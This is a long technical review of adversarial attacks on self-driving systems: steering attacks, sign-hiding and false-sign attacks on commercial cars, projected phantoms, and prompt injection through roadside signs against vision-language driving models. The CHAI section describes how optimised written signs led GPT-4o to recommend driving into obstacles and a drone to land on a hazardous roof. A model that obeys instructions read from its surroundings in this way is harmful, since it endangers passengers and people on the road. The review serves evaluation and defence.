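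Patel and colleagues tried two scenarios on an imitation-learning model. In one, a changing sequence of images made a car on a straight road turn into the wrong lane, and in heavy rain with traffic the car then hit another car and a two-wheeler. A single still image did not achieve this. In the other, a still image made a car that should have turned right continue straight towards the billboard. They report no success rates, so we know that such an attack can work but not how often. The still image's failure on the straight road is informative, though, because printed boards have to work there too.

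The billboard and the car existed only in the simulator, although NYU Tandon, the engineering school where the team worked, announced the result in words that suggest a real billboard beside a real highway.

### Lane centring and the driver's reaction time

Lane-centring software is a modular system in which a neural network detects the lane lines, a controller calculates the steering and the car carries it out. The driver is supposed to watch and take over if necessary. Sato and colleagues studied a white-box attack on the lane-centring software in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using patterns on the road surface that resemble dirt. Because a driver could take over, they counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's average reaction time to a hazard.

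In their set-up, a car's steering could change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees between camera frames. Even if the software commanded a 90-degree turn in one frame, a car at 45 mph would move no more than 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next. The bicycle model gives about the same distance if the limit applies to the angle of the steering wheel. At that rate, DeepBillboard's 19.8-degree error would take 0.8 seconds to reach the wheels in full.

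Under such a limit, the effects of successive frames build on one another. If the steering keeps turning at the maximum rate for 18 frames (0.9 seconds) at 45 mph, the bicycle model predicts that the car will end up about half a metre off its line, which is enough to leave a narrow local lane. If each of those frames instead moved the car a separate 0.3 millimetres, the total would be about 5 millimetres.

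To make a pattern that works across many frames, the program has to predict where each frame's error will take the car. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to calculate its next position, then transformed the recorded image to match. DAVE-2's simulator did something similar, but it assumed the ground was flat, which suits a pattern lying on the road much better than a billboard. Because parts of the steering controller have no usable gradient, the program instead optimised how much the detected lane bends.

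In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took less than 0.903 seconds on average. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The researchers also ran ten trials with a real vehicle, which hit dummy obstacles every time, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. In those trials, they fed the effects of the attack into the vehicle instead of having it drive over a printed pattern. The trials therefore show that the vehicle would carry out the wrong commands and that emergency braking would not prevent a collision, but not that the pattern would have fooled the camera on that road.

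The 2.5 seconds is an average, so some drivers would react faster. But the margin is wide enough that a warning given only when the car crosses the line would come too late for most drivers.

### Leading a car along another route

*Beyond Crash*, the 2026 study that put a screen on the back of a lead vehicle, also gives the attacker a feedback loop. Sun and colleagues prepared five images, each meant to make the following car turn strongly or slightly to one side or go straight. A camera on the back of the lead vehicle estimates how far the following car is from the attacker's chosen route and how much its heading differs from the route's. The program then displays the image that should best reduce these differences. Lane-keeping systems use the same principle to keep a car in its lane.

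This means the attack can still work when some images fail. After a change of image, the car's steering moved in the intended direction only 73% to 78% of the time on average, depending on the driving model. The next image could make up for a miss, which a fixed pattern could not do. By comparison, the painted lines of Boloor and colleagues produced the wrong turn in at most 26% of runs, though on an older model and at a single junction.

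The two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, are research systems that run in CARLA. Each reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Success declined with distance. Across both models, the attack worked in 25 of 26 runs with one intersection, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to causes such as simulator crashes, red lights that separated the vehicles, and narrow roads. On one route they varied the weather and light, and the car followed the whole route in 11 of 14 conditions. Two of the three failures were in heavy rain, and in the third, low sun reflected off the lead vehicle and changed the colours of the image.

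The published results include no control in which the lead vehicle takes the same route with a blank screen or an ordinary advertisement. Driving models can learn to follow the vehicle in front, so some cars might have gone the wrong way without any pattern on the screen. The changes in steering after each new image suggest that the images had an effect, but the results don't show how many of the 34 diversions depended on them.

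The small-vehicle test is much more limited. Sun and colleagues put a camera on a model car and streamed its images to a server running TCP, which sent back steering commands. Another model car drove ahead with a phone on its back displaying the patterns. They ran the test in two indoor settings, for about 18 and 12 seconds.

| Setting | Image on the phone | Average steering angle |
|---|---|---|
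| 1 | None | +1.4° |
| 1 | Left | −20.5° |
| 1 | Straight | −5.3° |
| 1 | Right | +13.1° |
| 2 | None | +0.3° |
| 2 | Right | +10.0° |
| 2 | Straight | +0.2° |

Negative angles are to the left, and the steering's full range was 60 degrees either way. The responses are large and in the intended directions, so the patterns still worked when shown on a real screen and seen through a camera. But the following car's only instruction was to go straight, and there were no junctions or destination to bring it back on course. The images also changed in a fixed order, so the test left out the feedback that made the attack work in simulation. The test is good evidence that a screen can steer this model at close range, but it provides little evidence about whether one could divert a full-size car across a city.

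### Models that plan a path

DeepBillboard attacked models that output a steering angle. SimLingo and TCP instead predict waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through, and a conventional controller turns these into steering and acceleration. The natural measure of error for them is therefore the sideways distance between the path planned with the pattern and the path planned without it.

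Waypoint errors are measured in metres, which avoids the confusion between steering-wheel and road-wheel angles. To compare them with older results, a tester can convert them to steering angles. A waypoint d metres to the side and x metres ahead lies on an arc with a curvature of about 2d/x². If the pattern moves a waypoint half a metre sideways at 10 metres ahead, the new arc has a radius of 100 metres, equivalent to about 23 degrees at the steering wheel in the car assumed above. The same shift at 20 metres ahead is equivalent to only about 6 degrees. Testers therefore have to report the distance to the waypoint along with the error.

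These models also receive the car's speed and information about the route, such as a target point from satellite navigation or an instruction to turn left. A picture can't change these inputs. The route information can guide each new plan back toward the route, which fits the attacks' lower success rate on routes with more intersections. But it didn't prevent most of the diversions, so a car with a route input isn't necessarily protected from these attacks.

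Some models predict speed separately from direction, so the tester has to compare both outputs. This comparison is still open-loop. The controller may smooth out a wrong plan that lasts one frame, or it may follow a small, steady error out of the lane. The tester needs a closed-loop run to see which happens.

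## Testing cars on sale

Testers of cars on sale normally have no access to the model weights, and often can't see what the camera detects. They have to judge an attack by the dashboard display and how the car drives. The best-known product tests have used road signs, lane markings, projected images and a painted wall. None of them used a billboard optimised to change the car's steering, as DeepBillboard does.

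### Thirty combinations, two successes

Two earlier papers had tested sign attacks on commercial cars, but each used one car model and tried each attack only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, including one that recognised both.

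Wang and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks: the 2018 stickers that Eykholt's group designed for object detectors, and two later attacks named SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They made each pattern twice, once with YOLOv5 as the surrogate and once with Faster R-CNN. With five pairings of car and sign, that gave 30 combinations. None of the attacks had available code, so they rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. In white-box tests, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results.

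The team put up the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. The timing for speed limits was different because these cars only show a new limit once it applies. Every car displayed the unaltered signs correctly in every run.

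| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign: combinations that worked | Speed limit: combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers by Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and both attacks worked in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, which had the highest published rate, failed every time, although its paper reported success against an unnamed commercial car. Each successful attack worked with one surrogate and failed with the other, so a tester who uses only one surrogate could easily miss a car's vulnerability.

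The two percentages measure different things. The original papers counted wrong outputs from research models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted combinations that defeated a complete product. When they ran the same attacks on six research detectors and counted frames, the average success rate was 39.1%, much closer to the published figure. This suggests that most of the drop comes from testing whole products instead of networks.

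### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues found that the drop is likely due in part to what they call spatial memorization, in which some cars store a sign together with its location and delete it only after passing that location. They displayed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory even after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for no more than about three seconds.

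A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the software could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack only has to work at one. If there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment j with probability p_j independently of the others, then

$$P_{hide}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_j,\qquad P_{appear}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

Suppose an attack succeeds or fails independently at each of ten moments as the car approaches. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign throughout the approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment produces a false sign at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Averaging over frames would give 90% for the hiding attack and 10% for the appearing attack, wrongly ranking the hiding attack as more effective.

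The number of moments is roughly d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect an unaltered sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. Wang and colleagues used this formula to estimate how often white-box attacks on stop signs would succeed over a whole approach. They measured the attacks on research detectors at up to 30 metres, then averaged the estimates over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

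| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers by Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has an appearing version. It fooled the detector in about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success rate over the approach was 87.6%.

These estimates assume the moments are independent, which they aren't. Consecutive views of a sign are very similar, so a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If all ten moments in the example succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real rates should fall between these figures and the earlier estimates.

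The formula also counts the hiding attack as failed if the car detects the sign at any point before reaching it. The stickers fooled the detector in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop even under hard braking, so in many of those close-range detections the sign would appear on the dashboard too late for the car to stop. The formula suits speed-limit signs better, because a new limit only applies from the sign onwards.

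Spatial memory also can't fully explain which cars resisted the attacks. The only car the attacks fooled had it, and the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks. Wang and colleagues call it one potential major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The cars' detectors may differ from one another, and from the surrogates, in ways that matter as much.

### What three slow runs can show

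Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph because that was the speed limit on the roof, which probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to store it, it has about 27 chances to do so at 5 mph but about five at 25 mph. By the formula above, a pattern that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in 6% of approaches at 5 mph and 57% at 25 mph. The formula exaggerates the difference by assuming that the chances are independent, but a faster car still gets fewer of them.

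Three runs are also very few. If an attack fails three times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 63%. Wang and colleagues respond that the result could have changed at many points in each run, yet no combination gave mixed results. This is reasonable evidence that repeating the same test would give the same result, but the runs shared the same print and nearly the same light, so they don't show how a second print or a cloudy day would affect the outcome.

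The team estimated that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, and the light would change in that time. A practical compromise is to screen every combination with three runs, then repeat the successes and a sample of the failures on different days and with new prints.

Wang and colleagues list five car models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't reveal which four they tested. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the figure counts every car those five brands sold, including the brand they didn't test, and assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system.

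The tests on the roof covered only hiding attacks on two types of sign. They also measured what the car displayed, not how it drove. A sign missing from the dashboard is dangerous only if the driver, or a function such as cruise control, relies on the car to detect it.

### False signs on two commercial cars

If spatial memory matters, appearing attacks should work better on real products. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one called DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector classifies as a particular traffic sign. In tests on cars from two leading brands, with two types of sign, it succeeded 97% of the time.

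This is what we would expect from spatial memory, but the pictures, cars and signs all differed from those in the earlier study. A proper test would compare a hiding attack and an appearing attack that have similar per-frame success on the same car.

Testing an appearing attack also requires checking that people don't see a sign in the picture. If they do, a car that detects a sign there is making an ordinary misreading. In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants recognised the pictures from an earlier method as ordinary traffic signs.

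In a simulator, DiffSign's false stop sign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every test, while the attacks used for comparison never did. The sign recognition in the two commercial cars accepted the false signs, but those tests don't show whether the cars would brake for them.

### Lane stickers and a piece of tape

Researchers had demonstrated attacks on cars on sale years before, though usually on one or two products and without reporting a success rate. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on a Tesla's lane detection. The lab had already broken into the car's computer, so it could feed images straight to the neural network and read the output, which an outsider could not normally do.

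Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a real lane line from a Tesla's lane detection. It succeeded only with patches that it considered so conspicuous that a driver would notice them, and it concluded that the lane detection was robust in good weather. The lab then placed a few small stickers on the road at an intersection to create a false lane. With Autosteer on, the car followed the stickers into the oncoming lane. The lab suggested that the software should have rejected a lane that led into oncoming traffic.

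Here too, making a false lane appear was easier than hiding a real one. The lab suspected this was because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would help it recognise a damaged lane but not reject a false one. The lab didn't cite spatial memory as a reason.

Tesla replied that the lane result was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. Drivers can do this, but it only helps if they react quickly enough. The lane-centring experiments in the previous section show that a car can leave its lane in under a second.

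The security company McAfee tested altered speed-limit signs on two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that stickers that fooled McAfee's own classifier also fooled the cars. The researchers then removed stickers until only a short piece of black tape remained. The car still read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph, and its cruise control began to speed it up. The tester braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

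The acceleration depended on an early version of the cruise control and on how the driver switched it on. The final alteration was no longer strictly an adversarial pattern, because nobody had optimised the tape. It worked by changing the shape of a digit, as dirt or damage might.

McAfee also tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera. The attack failed, but the researchers describe that testing as very limited.

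### Projected images and digital billboards

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of "phantoms", which are pictures of people, cars or signs projected or shown on a screen in view of a car. The tests used a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye device reported a false speed limit from a projected sign. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, the projections worked at night, when they were visible.

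Earlier, *MobilBye* (2019) tested a Mobileye 630 in a moving Renault by projecting false speed-limit signs from a drone. The device reported a limit of 90 km/h on a city road where the limit was 30. It ignored most of the unrealistic limits tested, such as 3 or 200 km/h, but read a projected 69 as 60. A filter for implausible values therefore gives little protection, because an attacker can project a plausible one.

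Nassi and colleagues then put a stop sign into a video advertisement. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a 42-inch television on a campus road stood in for a digital billboard. The stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second, and the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The project's web page and *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* give different durations for the shortest image that affected the Tesla, both under half a second.

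A camera can recognize a sign on a television close to the car much more easily than one on a billboard set back from the road. The demonstration shows that the software would stop for a picture of a sign, but not how far away the picture could be. The Tesla stopped even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found no object there. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked whenever one sensor reported an obstacle. Such a policy reduces missed obstacles but makes appearing attacks easier.

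*bAdvertisement* (2022) applies the idea to printed advertisements. The attacker breaks into a printing company's network and adds a hidden road sign to an advertisement before it goes to print. The attacker would not need to rent a billboard or go near the road. This gives billboard owners a reason to compare the finished print with the approved design.

### The painted wall

A phantom makes software brake for something that isn't there. In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober tested the reverse, with a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it. 98.7 The River's *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (2025) reports that a Tesla Model Y hit the wall at 40 mph, while a Lexus with a lidar system made by Luminar stopped. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so the painting doesn't hide the wall from it.

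*Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) summarises the objections to Rober's test. Rober used Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, instead of the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). He filmed several takes, and Luminar, which sells lidar, supplied the competing vehicle.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test on a closed course with FSD switched on. A Model Y with an older computer and FSD version 12.5 didn't react to the wall, and the driver had to brake on every attempt. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and version 13 showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself every time.

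The improvement may be real, but the test can't show what caused it because the vehicle, cameras, computer and software all changed at once, as did the test conditions. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) notes that daylight was fading during the Cybertruck's run, which made the wall stand out more, and that Paul's picture was less convincing than Rober's. A better test would alternate the two vehicles within the same hour and include a plain wall. If the older car also failed to stop for the plain wall, the picture wouldn't be the cause.

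Both videos are also out of date as evidence about current Teslas. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* describes a later version released for cars with the newer hardware. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the wall test on version 14. Test results for cars on sale should always state the hardware and software versions, because an update can remove a weakness or introduce one.

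### Evidence of attacks on public roads

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously using an adversarial pattern or a phantom against a car on a public road. Researchers or video makers carried out all the demonstrations above. Tesla told Keen Lab in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classes Rober's wall test as a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) rather than an incident, because it harmed nobody.

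The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but they would also be hard to recognise. An image on a digital billboard can disappear within a second and leave nothing at the scene. An investigator might mistake a sticker on a sign for vandalism and record the crash as driver error or a software fault. Confirming an attack would require the car's camera recording and a test of whether the object causes the same error again.

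Attackers may also have little reason to use adversarial objects. Someone who wants a driver to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, which also works on people. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, adds that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign would still brake for cross traffic. That should reduce collisions, provided the car detects the other vehicle in time. Braking for cross traffic wouldn't help against a false stop sign on a fast road, where the danger is that the car stops and is hit from behind.

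### Reporting a weakness to the maker

Security researchers usually report a weakness to the manufacturer privately and publish it later, a practice called responsible or coordinated disclosure. McAfee, whose policy was to wait at least 90 days, told Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published on 19 February 2020. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said its newer versions dealt with the problem.

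The waiting period works best when the maker can send out a fix before publication. Fixing a vision network may require new training data and new safety tests, and an older car's camera or chip may not support the improved network. Publication can therefore leave drivers of older cars exposed for years. This is a good reason to publish a test's design and results but withhold the adversarial pattern itself.

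Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results and agreed with them not to identify the cars. Keeping the cars anonymous protects owners from anyone who might copy the attack, but it also prevents owners from finding out whether their car is affected and other researchers from checking whether the maker has fixed the problem. A compromise would be to name the car and the corrected software version once most affected cars have the update.

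Carmakers don't always accept that a physical attack is a security flaw. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes Tesla as telling Keen Lab that its report wasn't eligible for an award under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Testers should ask in advance whether a maker's programme covers changes to the road or to signs.

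A useful report gives the carmaker enough detail to reproduce the error: the car's hardware and software versions, synchronised video of the road and the dashboard, the car's speed, the lighting and the exact object used. It should also include the failed runs and the control runs, so that the carmaker can tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

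## Testing driving models that read text

Some driving systems include a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. The model can read roadside signs, so an attacker can try to give it instructions by writing them on a sign. A tester has to check the model's chosen action as well as what it detects, because it may read the sign correctly and still choose the wrong action.

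### How words on a sign reach the driving decision

The developer gives the model a written prompt, such as a question about what the car should do next, along with the camera image. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the calculation as

$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big)$$

Here I is the image and p is the prompt. The vision encoder f_v and the tokenizer f_t turn them into lists of numbers of the same kind, and the language model f_l combines these to generate the answer y. At that stage, nothing reliably marks the words on a billboard as less authoritative than the words in the prompt. The model may therefore follow an instruction on a billboard instead of treating it as part of the scene. Security researchers call this weakness prompt injection.

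In DriveLM, a research system, the model receives images from six cameras and answers a series of questions about what is around the car, what other road users will do and what the car should do. The result is an action such as braking or turning left. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes other models that produce a planned path together with their written reasoning.

DeepBillboard's pattern has no meaning and depends on the weights of one steering model. An attacker who writes an instruction on a sign doesn't need the weights, because the instruction means much the same to any model that can read. But people can read the sign too, and a passer-by might report it.

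### CHAI: first the words, then the colours

CHAI searches for a single sign that makes the model choose the attacker's action in as many photographs as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i^{t}\big]$$

The settings π are the sign's words and appearance, g pastes the sign into photograph I_i, and y_i^t is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model f gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker has to know the prompt and query the model many times.

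The search has two stages because there are too many possible phrases to try each one in every colour. In the first stage, another language model writes a short phrase, and the program pastes it into the photographs in high-contrast colours and queries the target. The program then gives the result to the phrase-writing model, which writes another phrase, and this repeats until there are ten. In the second stage, the program samples combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the best, and samples more often from combinations similar to those.

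Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, using real street photographs with the sign pasted in. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the action the attacker wanted. On the photographs used in the search, attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 54.7% against InternVL2.5. The table gives the results for new photographs and for a test with a small robot car.

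| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, CHAI sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM's questions, new street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The sign had a large effect on GPT-4o. InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new street photographs even without a sign, so the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points.

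For the robot-car test, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and placed a second robot in front of the first as an obstacle. They define success as a command that makes the car move forward and collide. However, the success rates come from photographs taken by the robot's camera in different positions and light, and they report no drives or collisions. The test shows that the words survive printing and filming, which is less surprising for large letters than for a fine pattern, but not that a car would crash. It also lacked a blank sign for comparison, because the researchers removed the objects holding the signs for the photographs without an attack.

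The only vehicle that moved under attack was a simulated drone. It always landed on the safer of two roofs when neither had a sign, but it landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land".

### What colour and language change

In one example, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but went ahead when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. A test with only one black-and-white sign could therefore miss this failure.

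A further comparison tested the two stages separately on signs meant to make the car proceed. Against GPT-4o, a random phrase from the list with optimised colours succeeded 58% of the time, the phrases in plain colours 66%, and the full method 84%. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the words matter more than the appearance. The driving results support this only weakly, but the drone results are stronger evidence. In one drone task, a poorly chosen phrase never fooled GPT-4o even with optimised colours, while the listed phrases in plain colours succeeded 87% of the time.

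Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also made GPT-4o choose to turn left, so an attacker could use a language that few local people read. In another case, GPT-4o followed a CHAI sign even though a real stop sign was in view. These are all single examples without success rates.

The model's written reasons show that these attacks work without hiding objects from it. In the robot test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

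### Patches without words, and how well they transfer

Vision-language models can also be vulnerable to meaningless patterns. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) made patches for Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, the three driving models in the billboard study described earlier, and tested each patch on all three. One scene in the CARLA simulator had a patch on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk with a pedestrian, and the car approached at 30 km/h. The other was the highway scene from the billboard study.

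The three models answer in different formats, so the program scored every answer the same way, using a text encoder to measure how close it was in meaning to a target sentence. The program then adjusted the patch to bring the answers closer to the target. For the crosswalk, the target sentence was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear. The table shows the percentage of crosswalk frames in which each model recommended the unsafe action.

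| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The highway results were slightly higher. A single patch optimised on all three models succeeded 64% to 70% of the time, and combining the models' predictions as a defence still left attack success rates of 58% to 64%.

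Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. They report transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.92 across the two scenes. At the crosswalk, however, LeapVAD's patch succeeds 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, so its transfer rate should be 1.0. The paper prints 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by 84.4, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The highway table contains the same mistake.

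The correction reverses one of the paper's conclusions. The paper calls Dolphins the model most exposed to patches made for other models, and suggests that OmniDrive's different vision encoder partly isolates it from them. With the corrected figure, OmniDrive has the highest average incoming transfer rate, 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD. The plain success rates of patches made for other models average 63% to 65% on all three, so none is clearly more resistant.

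In the billboard study by Fernandez and colleagues, the models recommended the unsafe action in only 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without a patch. Neither study reports results for an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern, so some of the increase with a patch could come from having any busy image in view. The studies' attack success rates for OmniDrive on the highway differ by 10 percentage points, which suggests that small differences between models mean little.

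Both studies call their tests closed-loop, but the published procedure for the transfer study is to record each approach, sample a frame every half second and count unsafe recommendations. Neither study reports a collision or a changed path. The models gave the wrong recommendation for an average of six to eight sampled frames in a row, so a vote over three to five frames wouldn't remove these errors.

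At the crosswalk, LeapVAD's descriptions still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames, but it recommended the unsafe action in 68%, so it must have done both in at least 16%. As with CHAI, detecting the hazard didn't guarantee a safe decision. The count of mentions relied on keywords, including "crossing", so some may not have referred to a person.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found much weaker transfer in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* They added faint noise to whole images and optimised it on one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL. The noise produced the attacker's misleading instructions 85% to 94% of the time on that model, but at most 14% on InternVL3 and about 1% on GPT-4o. The noise was far fainter than a visible patch, and the model had to write a particular image-editing plan instead of choosing from a few driving actions. Either difference could explain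 the weaker transfer. A tester therefore can't assume either that a patch made on one vision-language model will work on another or that it will fail.

### Whether this applies to cars on the road

None of these experiments used a car on sale, and none of the papers identifies one in which a language model chooses the manoeuvres. Burbano and colleagues justify using off-the-shelf models by saying that commercial autonomous vehicles allow it, but they cite documentation for PX4, autopilot software best known for its use in drones. The results show a weakness in a type of model, but not how many cars have it.

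The risk in a particular car depends on what its language model can do:

- If the model only explains the car's behaviour or talks to passengers, a misleading sign can change its words but not the car's path.
- If it recommends actions to a separate planner, the planner may reject a dangerous one.
- If it outputs the path itself, a wrong decision goes straight to the controller.

One system can also combine several roles. LeapVAD has a fast process for real-time decisions and a slow one for complex reasoning, so a tester would need to know which one responds to signs. The tester can ask the maker whether the language model's output can change the steering, speed or route without the driver's approval. If the maker won't answer, the tester can compare how the car drives past a worded sign and a blank one on a closed road. A different path would show that text can affect the controls, but an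 unchanged path wouldn't rule it out.

The age of the models also matters, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and its successors may behave quite differently. When Chang and colleagues placed instructions in images, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading ones and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. A driving model that responded this way would be safer against false signs, but it would also ignore almost all real ones.

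### Which signs the car should obey

The simplest defence is to treat text in the scene as information and never as a command. A developer can put this rule in the prompt or cover all text in the image before the model receives it. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests both approaches on robot arms. Without a defence, printed instructions succeeded against GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials. The paper also measures whether the robot can still complete its tasks with a defence in place, which any test of a defence should include.

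Filtering text is difficult for a car because some text really is a command. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign reading "TURN RIGHT", which might direct traffic around a roadblock, belong to a car park or lead the car off a cliff. A filter based only on the words has to accept or reject all three. When the researchers removed all embedded instructions from images given to an image-editing program, it followed neither the misleading instructions nor the helpful ones.

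Their two driving examples show both kinds of error. In one edited street photograph, the model turned right because of a billboard even though its user had told it to drive ahead. In the other, it drove on past a "Road Closed" sign.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026), which concerns wearable cameras, proposes covering only suspicious text. This preserves more useful information, but the software still has to decide what is suspicious. Chang and colleagues make that decision in a separate step. The model lists all the text and symbols in the image in one call, decides whether they are helpful or misleading in a second, and plans the action in a third. In the image-editing tests on GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of misleading instructions to between 0.7% and 5.3%, depending on their wording, while the program still followed 81% to 100% of the helpful ones.

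Both added steps are necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading instructions 5.5% of the time with no defence and 36% of the time with only the first step, presumably because writing the text down drew the model's attention to it. With only the second step, it ignored nearly all the helpful instructions.

This may not be enough for a car. The full method corrected both edited street photographs, but two photographs are too few to estimate a success rate. Three calls in sequence also take longer than one, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in each extra second. If the second step classes a sign as helpful, the third follows the sign instead of the user, so a convincing false detour sign would determine the whole plan. The method also still let through 34% to 56% of misleading instructions when tested against noise optimised with access to the model's weights.

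Checking who put up the sign would be better than checking its wording, but Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication requires a known set of trusted people. Public roads have no such set, and cars have to respond to road crews and flaggers they have never encountered. Comparing the sign with a map isn't reliable either, because the map may not show a genuine temporary closure.

Burbano and colleagues argue that the system should judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the circumstances. One way to apply this is to let scene text make the car more cautious but never less. The car could stop for a "Road Closed" sign, but it would not obey a "Proceed" sign while pedestrians were in the crossing. This would block the most dangerous CHAI attacks if the car still detects the pedestrians. It would not prevent signs from causing false stops or detours, though human drivers might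 also obey those signs.

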